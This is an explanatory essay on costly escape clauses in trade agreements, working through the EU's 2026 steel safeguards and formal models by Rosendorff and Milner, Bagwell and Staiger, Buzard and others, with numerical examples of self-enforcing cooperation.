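# Costly escape clauses and the tradeoff between flexibility and credibility: the formal models and what they imply for AI agents

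## What is a costly escape clause, and what does it trade off?

An escape clause is a term in an agreement that lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaching or ending the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) observe in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that almost every trade agreement has one. Monetary arrangements have them too. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, mentions governments that suspend the gold standard in a crisis or change an exchange rate they had agreed to hold fixed. The clause is costly when the party using it has to give something up. How much it gives up affects both the promise's credibility (how strongly others expect the party to keep it) and its flexibility (the party's ability to depart from it when keeping it would be too burdensome).

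The European Union's quotas on electrical steel are a recent example. Like other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU has promised its trading partners that it will keep its tariffs below agreed ceilings. After imports put heavy pressure on its makers of grain-oriented electrical steel, a material used in power transformers, the EU imposed provisional quotas with price thresholds on 18 September 2026. In *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026), the European Commission explained the step by pointing to excess capacity around the world and the closure of other export markets.

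The EU did this under an escape clause. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* allows a member to restrict imports of a product when a surge in them causes or threatens "serious injury" to the domestic industry. A provisional measure can last up to 200 days, and a full one up to four years, or eight with extensions. Afterwards, the member may not apply another safeguard to that product for as long as the measure lasted, and for at least two years in most cases.

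The member must also try to offer the affected exporters concessions of equivalent value. If the two sides reach no deal within 30 days, the exporting countries may suspend equivalent concessions, though they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. All of this is part of the price of exit, which is whatever a party must give up to use the clause, whether money, a lost concession, political standing or later rights.

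### Other ways out of a promise

A party that uses an escape clause still owes its original promise and has to resume keeping it later. By contrast, a party that breaches stops doing what it promised, and its partners may treat that as a violation. Withdrawal ends the party's membership and obligations, renegotiation replaces the old promise with a new one, and an expiry date lets the promise lapse without anybody having to act. An escape clause also differs from a standing exception. *Making and Bending International Rules* gives the example of a ban on toys with lead paint, which a country could keep indefinitely under trade law, whereas a safeguard is for a shock that people expect to pass.

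Governments can move from one of these exits to another, as the EU has just done with ordinary steel. Its safeguard on a wide range of steel products ended on 30 June 2026, when it reached the eight-year limit, according to Chambers' legal briefing *Steel still standing*. Import pressure continued, as the Commission had warned in the proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *Negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity on the Union steel market* (2025). So on 1 July a new regulation cut the duty-free quotas by about 47 per cent from their 2024 level and doubled the duty on imports above them to 50 per cent, according to the European Commission's *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*. Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty at the base of WTO law, lets governments renegotiate tariff promises. The EU negotiated with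 its partners under that article to square the new regulation with its WTO promises, as EU Reporter's *EU steel industry* (2026) recorded in April.

At a committee meeting in October, reported by the WTO (2026), Japan objected that the new terms seemed designed to keep up restrictions equivalent to the expired safeguard. The EU answered that the measure was not a safeguard, although the Commission's page for traders has the word in its title. The label matters because a safeguard has to end, while a renegotiated tariff can stay in place. A time limit on an escape clause does little to constrain governments if they can continue the same restriction under another article.

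### Why promise anything?

A government that expects emergencies could promise nothing and set its tariffs each year as it sees fit. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why always doing what is best at the time can turn out badly, even for a well-informed government that wants only what its citizens want.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the best thing to do is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could commit to leaving the plain unprotected, people wouldn't build there.

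The general argument needs only two periods. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the decisions of everybody else, and $S$ the social objective. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on the policy they expect in period 2 as well as on the current one: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and then $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. When period 2 arrives, $x_1$ is already history. A government doing its best from there chooses $\pi_2$ so that

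$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A government choosing the whole plan in advance would set a longer expression to zero, with this term added to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The added term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. Unless it is zero, when the time comes the government will not want to carry out the plan that was best in advance. Economists call this time inconsistency. It arises because nothing makes the later government take account of expectations that people formed before it acted. Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the problem can occur even when the later government weighs the entire future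 correctly.

Tariff promises have the same weakness. A foreign steelmaker builds a mill, and a foreign government opens its own market, because they expect the EU market to stay open. Once the mill is built, the EU can protect its own producers without undoing the investment. A party's temptation is what it gains in the current period by breaking its promise. It is small in a quiet year and perhaps very large when a steel town is about to lose its plant.

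### Why not list the exceptions?

A contingent contract, which states in advance what each party must do in each circumstance, might avoid both the harshness of a rigid promise and the looseness of having no promise. But the parties would quickly run into events they had not thought of. GATT negotiators acknowledged this problem in 1947, when they made "unforeseen developments" a condition of emergency relief in Article XIX (text kept by the National Library of New Zealand).

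Other circumstances cannot be checked from outside. Outsiders can measure a country's steel imports, but not how close its cabinet is to losing its majority over steel. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) therefore treats political pressure as private information, meaning facts about a party's circumstances that the other parties cannot observe.

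*Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi 2011) describes a model, which Maggi built with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger, in which an agreement costs more to write the more policies and contingencies it covers. Governments in the model therefore leave some things out deliberately and end up with tariff ceilings. They may also do well to let tariffs rise when import demand is high, even if demand has no bearing on the ideal tariff, because a government is most tempted to get around its tariff promise with domestic subsidies when trade volumes are large. An incomplete contract is one that leaves some circumstances unaddressed, or cannot condition on them because no court or partner can observe them.

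State verification, a check on whether the claimed emergency is real, helps but usually costs something. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) builds its model around that expense. The WTO requires an investigation before a full safeguard, and a finding of threat must rest on facts and "not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". But the importing country's own authorities conduct the investigation, which gives exporters little reassurance.

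A cost of exit can work without anyone checking how bad the emergency is, provided it deters a party with a small problem but not a party with a large one. Economists call a rule incentive compatible when each party does best by acting on its true circumstances instead of misrepresenting them. Without a cost or a check, reserving the clause for severe shocks is another promise that is best to make in advance but inconvenient to keep later. Obstfeld makes this point about exchange rates, arguing that an unconstrained policymaker will use the discretion all the time.

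### When a party leaves, and when it should

Let $b$ be a party's temptation, meaning what it would gain by leaving, $p$ the price of exit, and $h$ the harm its exit does to the others. The party leaves when $b > p$. Leaving is efficient, meaning the party gains more than the others lose, when $b > h$. The party may therefore leave when leaving is inefficient ($p < b < h$) or stay when leaving would be efficient ($h < b < p$).

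If $p < b < h$, the party leaves even though it gains less than the others lose, which is called opportunistic exit. If $h < b < p$, the party stays even though it gives up more than its partners would have lost. When $h$ is known and never changes, setting $p = h$ prevents both mistakes. This is the idea behind what lawyers call efficient breach, where a party may choose to leave but must pay for the damage if it does.

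But harm varies, and a fixed price can't adjust to it. In an invented example, temptation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and harm is 4 half the time and 8 the other half, independently of temptation. The injured party receives the price.

| Price of exit | Periods with an exit | Opportunistic exits | Periods in which the party wrongly stays | Average loss per period from both errors |
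|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 1.0 |

Raising the price from 4 towards 8 prevents some opportunistic exits but causes some mistaken stays. The best price here is 6, the average harm, and it still leads to the wrong decision in a fifth of all periods. Free exit is the worst option, worse even than a price of 10, which amounts to having no clause.

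The share of periods with an exit is a poor guide to how well the clause is working. A party that made no mistakes would leave in 40 per cent of periods, and a party that does make mistakes leaves just as often at a price of 6. At the October committee meeting, Switzerland pointed out that the agenda held a record 48 items on safeguard actions. That trend would fit a price set too low, but it would fit a rise in genuine emergencies just as well.

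The table also depends on who receives the money. If the price goes to the injured party, it is a compensatory transfer and cancels out when both sides' gains and losses are added together. If the price is lost to everyone, it is a deadweight cost and reduces the total at every exit. This changes the result in the invented case, where any deadweight price below 10 leaves the two sides together worse off than if nobody could ever leave.

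One reason to design such a clause is that an agreement nobody can ever leave may not be possible. *Safeguard Actions*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, presents safeguards as giving governments flexibility to open their markets that they would otherwise lack, and Rosendorff and Milner likewise argue that many trade agreements would be politically impossible without them. This is hard to test because treaties that governments refused to sign leave little trace. A government that has signed can also leave, and this possibility is easier to analyse.

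### What keeps a party from walking out

No outside authority can force a sovereign government to honour a trade agreement, or to accept a penalty for leaving it. The agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies only because it values the future benefits more than the gain from breaking the agreement now.

The standard model is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two countries each choose between low and high tariffs. Each gains in that period by choosing high tariffs, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both choose high than when both choose low. They would both choose high if they played only once, but when the game repeats, each can threaten to end cooperation if the other cheats. In the harshest version of this threat, called the grim trigger, a country keeps its tariffs low until the other cheats and then keeps them high forever.

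How much this threat weighs depends on the discount factor $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Let $P$ be a country's payoff per period when both cooperate and $N$ its payoff when neither does. Cheating brings $b$ once and costs $P - N$ in every later period, so the country keeps its promise as long as

$$b \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(P-N), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \delta \ge \frac{b}{b + P - N}.$$

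Suppose cooperation is worth 2 more per period than no cooperation, and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.75. Future cooperation is then worth $3 \times 2 = 6$ today. In an ordinary year, the temptation to cheat is 3, so the country keeps its tariffs low. In a crisis, the temptation is 8, so the country cheats and cooperation ends permanently. Without an escape clause, the agreement would survive that crisis only if $\delta$ were at least 0.8. Rosendorff and Milner show that a rigid agreement has to withstand the largest temptation that can ever occur.

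Suppose the agreement now has an escape clause with a price of 5 and, for simplicity, the value of future cooperation stays at 6. In the crisis, the country can take 8, pay 5 and keep future cooperation worth 6, for a total of 9. Cheating would give it only 8, because cooperation would end, so the country pays to use the clause. The partner tolerates the suspension because it may need the same relief one day. Someone has to confirm that the country paid. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the international institution does this, informs the other members and leaves any punishment to them.

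At a price of 7, the country would cheat rather than use the clause, because cheating would leave it with 8 and escaping with only 7. At a price of 2, it would use the clause even in ordinary years. In this example, the price has to be between 3, the ordinary temptation, and 6, the value of staying on good terms.

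## How high should the price of exit be when future political pressure is unknown?

The last example held the value of future cooperation fixed at 6, but that value depends on the price of exit. A country gets less from an agreement when it expects to pay to leave occasionally, and to suffer when its partner leaves, than when it expects perfect compliance. Rosendorff and Milner model two countries that choose the price before they know how much political pressure they will face. The agreement's value to a country then determines the highest price it would pay.

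### Governments under changing pressure

One firm in each country sells the same good in both markets. A tariff at home, $t$, raises the home firm's profits, and a tariff abroad, $t^*$, lowers them. In each period the home government's payoff is

$$W(t,t^*) = CS(t) + \gamma\,\Pi(t,t^*) + tM(t).$$

$CS$ is the benefit to consumers, which falls as the tariff rises; $\Pi$ is the firm's profit; and $tM$ is the revenue from taxing imports $M$. The uncertain term is $\gamma$, the weight the government gives to profits. It varies randomly from period to period and independently between the countries. Rosendorff and Milner don't specify the cause, which might be a price shock, a new technology or a change in campaign finance rules. Each government knows its own current $\gamma$ but not the other's, and neither knows any future value.

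For any pair of weights, a country has four possible payoffs. It gets $P$ if both countries set the tariffs that maximise their joint payoff, $N$ if each does what is best for itself, $D$ if it alone departs from the joint tariffs, and $S$ if only its partner does. Since $D > P > N > S$, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation to depart, $D - P$, grows with $\gamma$. The joint tariffs depend on both governments' weights, but neither government can observe the other's. The model does not specify how they would learn them, a problem that is central to Bagwell and Staiger's own work.

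### Keep, escape or defect

An escape clause gives each country a third choice. The country can keep its promise, depart from it without paying (defect), or depart from it and pay a price $k$ (escape). Its own payoff in that period is as follows.

| | Partner keeps its promise | Partner escapes | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps its promise** | $P$ | $S$ | $S$ |
| **Country escapes** | $D-k$ | $N-k$ | $N-k$ |
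| **Country defects** | $D$ | $N$ | $N$ |

A country that keeps its promise gets $S$ whether its partner escapes or defects, so it never receives the price $k$. In the model, $k$ is therefore a deadweight cost, although the main real-world example, GATT compensation, does go to the injured exporters.

Within a single period, a country always gains exactly $k$ more by defecting than by escaping, so it pays the price of escape only to preserve future cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner therefore describe a strategy with two cut-offs. The country keeps its promise when temptation is below $k$, escapes when temptation is between $k$ and a higher value $K$, and defects when temptation and price are both above $K$.

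$K$ is the price at which a country would be indifferent between paying to escape and defecting. The size of the temptation doesn't affect this choice, because the country gains the same amount from it either way. So if the price is no higher than $K$, even a country facing a huge temptation will use the escape clause rather than breach the pact. The pact therefore only has to be strong enough to get countries to pay the price, not to make them resist the largest temptation.

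Their Proposition 1 is that two countries following this strategy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Corollary 1 is that some agreement with an escape clause is at least as good for both countries as an agreement without one. This is nearly automatic, because if the price of exit is so high that neither country ever uses the clause, the agreement works like one without it. Whether the clause makes the agreement strictly better depends on the model's parameter values.

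### The limits in numbers

Suppose temptation is 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, independently in the two countries, and each departure reduces the partner's payoff by 5. Each country's payoff is 0 if both always keep their promises. Without an agreement, both depart in every period. Each then gains $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ on average and loses 5, for an average payoff of −3.1.

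A rigid pact backed by permanent punishment is therefore worth 3.1 per period. It survives a crisis only if

$$10 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 3.1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \frac{10}{13.1} \approx 0.76.$$

Now add a clause with a price between 1 and 10. Countries escape only in a crisis, so on average each gains $0.1 \times (10-k)$ from its own escapes and loses $0.1 \times 5$ from its partner's. That comes to $0.5 - 0.1k$ per period, which is $3.6 - 0.1k$ better than no agreement. A country in crisis pays if

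$$k \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(3.6 - 0.1k), \quad \text{which gives} \quad K = \frac{3.6\,\delta}{1-0.9\,\delta}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.5, $K$ is about 3.3, so any price above 1 and up to 3.3 keeps the pact in place. At a price of 1 or below, the countries would leave in ordinary periods as well. As the countries become less patient, the highest workable price falls, reaching 1 at a discount factor of about 0.22, and below that discount factor no price keeps the pact in place.

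A rigid pact between countries with a discount factor of 0.5 still has some value, because both would keep it until the first crisis. The chance that neither has a crisis in a given period is 0.81, so the pact would last about five periods on average. Its total discounted value, compared with no agreement, is $3.6/(1 - 0.81 \times 0.5) \approx 6.1$. With an escape clause priced just above 1, the total is 7.0.

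Nobody receives the price of exit, so the countries want the lowest price that still deters exits in ordinary periods. At a price just above 1, each country gets about 0.4 per period more than it would from perfect compliance, because a country that exits in a crisis gains 10 while its partner loses only 5. At a price of 5, that advantage is gone. Even countries patient enough to sustain a rigid pact do better with a low-priced escape clause, but they would do worse with one priced at 8.

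### When a rigid pact is better

Suppose the partner now loses 12 from each departure, with everything else unchanged. Having no agreement gives −10.1 per period, so a rigid pact holds if the discount factor is at least $10/20.1$, or about 0.50. Using the clause in a crisis is now opportunistic exit, because the country gains 10 while its partner loses 12. If they use the clause, each country gets $-0.2 - 0.1k$ per period, at best about −0.3, compared with 0 under a rigid pact that holds, so patient countries are better off without a usable clause.

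For less patient countries, with discount factors between about 0.09 and 0.50, a rigid pact would break at the first crisis. The escape clause preserves the pact by allowing an exit that does more harm than good.

| Discount factor | Harm of 5: prices that work | Harm of 5: rigid pact | Harm of 12: prices that work | Harm of 12: rigid pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | breaks in a crisis | above 1, up to 2.4 | breaks in a crisis |
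| 0.3 | above 1, up to 1.5 | breaks in a crisis | above 1, up to 4.1 | breaks in a crisis |
| 0.5 | above 1, up to 3.3 | breaks in a crisis | above 1, up to 9.0 | holds |
| 0.8 | any between 1 and 10 | holds | any between 1 and 10 | holds |

This offers a second explanation for a pattern Rosendorff and Milner point out. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most of the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements had no clause for temporary suspension, though some let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner think arms control exposes leaders to fewer sudden domestic pressures than trade does. But the harm a suspension does to the other side may matter just as much. If a brief suspension could do lasting damage, both sides may prefer a rigid treaty even when their domestic politics are volatile.

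Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, models a similar tradeoff. Greater rigidity makes full compliance more likely but the regime less stable, while deeper commitments reduce both compliance and stability. Johns therefore expects deep agreements to be less rigid, after controlling for the benefits of liberalisation.

### Does some price always work?

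Rosendorff and Milner state that an escape clause makes cooperation possible at any discount factor, as long as the price is low enough. The example contradicts this for any useful meaning of cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.2 and a harm of 5, the ceiling on the price is about 0.9, and at that price both countries pay to leave in every period, so in effect they have no agreement.

The statement holds only because the paper defines a period as cooperative if a country either keeps its promise or uses the clause. At a price of zero, two countries that always escape count as cooperating, even though their tariffs are exactly what they would have been anyway.

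The proof in their appendix also contains a timing error. It compares the value of cooperating from the current period onwards with the value of punishment from the next period onwards. At a price of zero, this makes staying in the agreement look better by $N$, one period's payoff. If both values are counted from the next period, the difference is zero, and the proof no longer guarantees that some positive price will work.

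There is also a lower limit on how patient countries must be to cooperate when temptations vary smoothly, rather than taking only two values, and don't bunch near zero. A very low price deters only very small temptations, which are rare, so cutting the price also cuts the value of the agreement that the payment is meant to protect. If the countries are impatient enough, the price exceeds that value however low it is set. The clause lowers the minimum discount factor at which countries can cooperate, from 0.76 to 0.22 in the example, but does not remove it.

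### Agreeing on the price

Before the trade game begins, the two countries bargain over the price of exit, $k$. They agree easily in the model because they are identical and neither knows its future pressures. Both want the price that maximises the expected value of the agreement, or $K$ if that price would be too high to sustain (Proposition 2). Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that unequal countries would disagree, because a government that special interests easily capture would want a low price and a more insulated one would want a high price. They leave that case to later work.

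They also conclude that the agreed price will be moderate, and here the mathematics does not support them. Let $G(k)$ be the probability that a country keeps its promise at price $k$. The appendix looks for the best price by setting the first derivative of the agreement's value to zero. At that point the second derivative has the sign of

$$2G' + 2(A-B)(G')^2 + \frac{1-G}{G'}\,G'',$$

where $A$ is the average of $N-S$ and $B$ the average of $D-P$. The authors assume that $A$ exceeds $B$ and that $G$ has an increasing hazard rate, which means that as the price rises, a further small increase deters a growing share of the exits that remain. Under that assumption the last term is greater than $-G'$, so the whole expression is positive. The price they have found is a minimum.

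A higher price of exit is a burden only when a country pays it. As the price rises, fewer countries exit, so each further increase adds less burden and deters a larger share of the remaining exits. Once an increase brings a net benefit, further increases do too, until no country exits. In the two-state example, a low but positive price is best because temptation is either 1 or 10, so a price just above 1 deters every ordinary exit and adds little burden. In other cases, the ceiling $K$ may force the price down. Whether a moderate price is best therefore depends on how temptation is distributed, and uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee it.

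Real governments also have several exits. Under GATT, a government could avoid the compensation that came with the escape clause by imposing antidumping duties instead, on the ground that foreign firms were selling below a fair price. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and antidumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970. These counts fit their prediction that governments use an exit less when its price is higher, although the two instruments differ in other ways. They also suggest that the relevant $k$ is the price of the cheapest exit available.

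### Does flexibility make agreements easier to conclude?

A pact that lasts is worth fighting over. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two deals before they can start cooperating. One state prefers the first deal and the other the second, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Let $x - y$ be the annual difference between a state's better and worse deal, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the annual costs of having no agreement, and $r$ the discount rate, which is low when states are patient. If neither gives in at once, the expected wait is

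$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

With a difference of 1, costs of 5 each and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected wait is one year. At 5 per cent it is two years, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. Patient states gain more from winning the better deal and lose less by waiting for it. So patience can make an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes the agreement easier to enforce.

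Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clauses weaken this effect. The original division of the gains is less permanent because a country can later depart from terms it dislikes. Countries also can't be certain who will gain from which terms, because they don't know where the next shock will fall.

Their formal result doesn't establish this, however, because it shows only that an agreement with a clause can be enforced at more discount factors. The countries in their model can't deadlock over the price, because they are identical and want the same one. In Fearon's model, states bargain seriously only if they expect to be able to enforce the result. A clause that makes a pact enforceable may therefore prompt serious negotiations that wouldn't otherwise happen, but also give the states a reason to hold out for better terms.

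The clause may not shorten the wait by much either. If suspensions wiped out a tenth of the difference between the two deals, the expected wait in the example with a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from one year to about 0.9 years. The delays in Fearon's model also depend partly on there being only two possible deals. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. With private information, the prediction is ambiguous. Flexibility probably helps most where a government would otherwise refuse to sign anything, and less where governments want a deal but disagree about its terms.

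### Lobbies that respond to the clause

Firms create some of the political pressure that the model treats as an outside shock, and they know the rules. *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (2016), a chapter of *Making and Bending International Rules*, argues that the main existing explanation of flexibility conflicts with governments' domestic reasons for signing trade agreements. If one of those reasons is to resist protectionist industries, an escape clause that governments can use whenever those industries push hard enough works against that aim.

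Buzard (2020), in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, models this by letting the weight on profits depend on both an outside shock $s$ and the industry's lobbying effort $e$. The governments sign the agreement, the shock occurs, the industry decides how much to lobby, and then the government sets its tariff. If the clause allows a higher tariff whenever total pressure is high, and the industry wants a tariff at least that high, the industry will lobby enough to trigger the clause even when the shock is small, so the lower, normal tariff never applies. The pressure on the government is real, so checking whether it reports that pressure honestly would not help.

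Charging the government for exit may not solve the problem, because the industry gets the tariff while the rest of the country bears the cost. Buzard shows that side payments can make governments report political pressure truthfully but still leave the industry free to create that pressure in every period.

The lower limit on the price rises if an industry can spend to increase its government's temptation to exit. In the example with a harm of 5, suppose each unit the industry spends raises temptation by 1, and one period of protection is worth 3 to it. In an ordinary period it would spend up to 3, raising temptation from 1 to as much as 4, so the price has to be above 4 to deter exits in ordinary periods. But at a discount factor of 0.5 the countries would pay no more than 3.3, so no price works. The discount factor now has to exceed about 0.56, where 0.22 was enough before. The clause is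 worth less even to patient countries. Its best price rises from just above 1 to just above 4, which reduces its advantage over perfect compliance from 0.4 per period to 0.1.

Buzard's remedy is to tie the clause to economic facts that outsiders can verify, and to allow only as much protection as the economic injury requires. Lobbying can't create an import surge, and a government that gives its industry more than the permitted tariff openly breaches the agreement. This may be why the WTO's safeguard rules depend on imports and injury, not on political pressure. But such a clause gives no relief from a purely political shock. If imports are flat, a government close to losing its majority can't use the clause, so it is as constrained as it would be under a rigid pact and may defect.

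An industry may even prefer the pact to collapse, since high tariffs would then become permanent. Buzard finds that patient industries lobby harder for a breach, so patience can undermine an agreement as well as support it. In Buzard's related paper *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying*, a longer trade war deters the government more but also rewards the industry more, so the best punishment has a limited length that depends on the industry's political influence. The permanent punishment in the two-state example would be too long if lobbies could trigger it.

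Some costs do fall on the industry. Buzard points out that the WTO's waiting period between safeguards on the same product reduces the protection its producers can hope for later. This gives them a reason to save the clause for a real emergency, which compensation paid by their government does not.

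## How can an agreement without an outside enforcer survive changing temptations?

A costly escape clause leaves the promise unchanged and charges a party for departing from it. The parties can instead ask less of each other whenever temptation is high, so that nobody gains by cheating or has to pay for an exception. This idea comes from the study of price-fixing cartels, whose members, like governments, have no court to enforce their promises.

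Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, consider $N$ firms that sell the same good at the same constant cost. At the start of each period they all see how strong demand is, and then they set their prices simultaneously. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market. If each firm's share of the cartel's profit is $\Pi$, the cheat gets $N\Pi$, a gain of $(N-1)\Pi$. From the next period on, every firm sells at cost, so the cheat loses all its future profits, which are worth $K$. The firms keep to the cartel price as long as

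$$(N-1)\,\Pi \le K, \quad \text{or} \quad \Pi \le \frac{K}{N-1}.$$

Demand in each period is independent of demand in the one before, so $K$ is the same in a boom as in a slump. But the gain from cheating grows with demand. The firms therefore charge the full monopoly price up to a certain level of demand, and above that level they hold profit at the cap. Since they sell more in a bigger boom, they have to lower the price to do this.

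Suppose there are two firms, and buyers will pay up to 1 above cost. Each firm sells 2 units in a normal period and 10 in a boom, and the two are equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.6, an income of 1 per period starting next period is worth 1.5 today. If the firms always charged the full price, each would earn 6 per period on average, so its future profits would be worth 9. But undercutting the other firm in a boom would gain it an extra 10, so the cartel would break up. If they charge only 0.6 above cost in booms, each earns 6 in a boom and 4 per period on average. Its future profits are then worth 6, the same as the gain from undercutting in a boom. The cartel can survive because the lower price reduces future profits by 3 but reduces the gain from undercutting by 4.

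Nobody cheats in this model, so the punishment never happens. The 1984 version of the paper supports the model with American cement prices from 1947 to 1981, which fell 0.5 to 1 per cent relative to other prices for each extra percentage point of economic growth. It also cites the railway cartel between Chicago and New York in the 1880s, whose worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years with the largest rail shipments.

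The railway evidence covers only seven years, and it fits the main model less well than it first appears. The railway cartel broke down openly, whereas in the main model firms lower the price just enough to prevent a breakdown. Rotemberg and Saloner explain the railway breakdowns with a simpler version in which firms can only collude fully or compete fully. That restriction would destroy the cartel in the example, because with no profit in booms, a firm's future profits would be worth 1.5, less than the 2 it gains by undercutting in a normal period.

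### The largest promise that holds

The same reasoning applies to any promise that can vary in size. Let $x$ be the size of the promise, such as how far a government cuts its tariff below the level it would choose on its own. Suppose that cheating gains $\theta x^2$, where $\theta$ measures how tempting the circumstances are. The square reflects the fact that a small cut from a government's preferred tariff costs it almost nothing, while each further cut costs more than the last. If the future of the agreement is worth $V$, the party keeps its promise when

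$$\theta x^2 \le V, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x \le \sqrt{\frac{V}{\theta}}.$$

A fourfold rise in $\theta$ therefore halves the largest promise that the party will keep.

$V$ depends on what the parties expect to promise each other later. Suppose that when both keep a promise of size $x$, each gains $x$ in that period compared with having no agreement. The discount factor is 0.8, so a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 4 today. In each period $\theta$ is either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and both parties can see which.

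| Type of promise | Promise when $\theta = 1$ | Promise when $\theta = 4$ | Average promise | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every period | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Suspended when temptation is high | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Relaxed when temptation is high | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 9 |

The parties must be willing to keep a rigid promise even in the worst periods, which limits it to 1. Suspending it completely in those periods allows a larger promise the rest of the time, but the average is no higher. Relaxing it by half more than doubles the average, because the parties still gain something in bad periods and therefore have more to lose by cheating in good ones. The bad periods still reduce what the parties can promise in good ones. If $\theta$ were always 1, they could sustain a promise of 4 instead of 3.

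### Tariffs that rise with imports

Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, apply this to trade. After the Second World War, governments cut their ordinary tariffs a long way but kept adding special restrictions when imports surged. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, these restrictions help cooperation survive, though one could read them as a sign that it was failing.

A large country that taxes imports pushes down the price foreign exporters receive, so foreigners in effect pay part of the tax. The more the country imports, the more it gains this way. The model has two countries and one good, and the free-trade volume $m$ changes at random from period to period. Free trade gives the highest joint payoff at every volume, so the only reason to allow a tariff is to stop the countries from cheating.

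In the 1988 working paper, each country can tax the good as it crosses the border, whether it is the importer or the exporter. Let $t$ be the tax that both have agreed to charge, and $\beta$ the amount by which demand in each country falls when the price rises by 1. Working through the paper's linear demand curves, a country that cheats by choosing its own best tax gains

$$\frac{(m - 2\beta t)^2}{6\beta}.$$

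With free trade, $t$ is zero, and the countries resist cheating as long as $m$ is no greater than $\bar m = \sqrt{6\beta V}$. Above that volume, the lowest tax that prevents cheating is

$$t = \frac{m - \bar m}{2\beta}.$$

This tax removes half of the trade above the threshold, so trade still rises in a surge, but by less. If governments are patient enough, $\bar m$ exceeds the largest possible trade volume and they never need the tax.

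The real-world counterpart of the export tax in Bagwell and Staiger's model is the voluntary export restraint, under which the exporting country limits its own sales and its firms collect the higher price. Bagwell and Staiger also read GATT's safeguard clause as a way to relax the promise when trade is unexpectedly high. The WTO's three-year delay on retaliation fits this reading, since it applies only when imports have risen in absolute terms, which customs statistics can show. The duty to offer compensation fits Rosendorff and Milner's costly escape clause better.

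The model also predicts larger tariffs when a surge is unusual for its sector. Because the gains from open trade grow faster than trade volume, a sector with large swings has more to lose from a tariff war, so governments can tolerate a given surge there with less protection. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory on American antidumping and safeguard tariffs. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements* (2009), covers 1997 to 2006 and measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each variable. Faster import growth raised the probability of an antidumping tariff by 35 per cent, while more variable import growth lowered it by 76 per cent. The probability rose by 88 per cent where supply and demand responded less to price and a tariff can therefore shift more of its cost to foreigners.

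The first result alone would be weak evidence, because an industry hit by imports will lobby for protection whether or not its government is trying to preserve an agreement. Lobbying alone explains the other two results less easily. Bown and Crowley's main findings also held when they added political measures to the analysis.

### When the shock lasts

So far, we have assumed that high temptation today does not predict high temptation later. If high demand is likely to continue, a firm that cheats gains more today but also loses more future profit. In the cartel example, a permanent boom would make future profits at the full price worth 15, compared with a gain of 10 from undercutting, so the firms would no longer need to lower the price.

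In the formula for the largest promise, the value of the future, $V$, now changes with temptation, $\theta$. If temptation rises fourfold and the value of the future doubles, the promise shrinks by about 29 per cent instead of by half. If both rise fourfold, it doesn't shrink. A recession that halves $V$ but leaves $\theta$ unchanged also shrinks the promise by about 29 per cent.

*Protection and the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger 2003) explains why governments might be more protectionist in recessions. Trade grows quickly in a boom, and the prospect of further growth lets governments sustain lower tariffs than they can in a slump. An import surge that is not part of such an upswing still leads to higher tariffs. The same rise in imports can therefore lead to higher or lower tariffs, depending on whether governments expect trade to keep growing.

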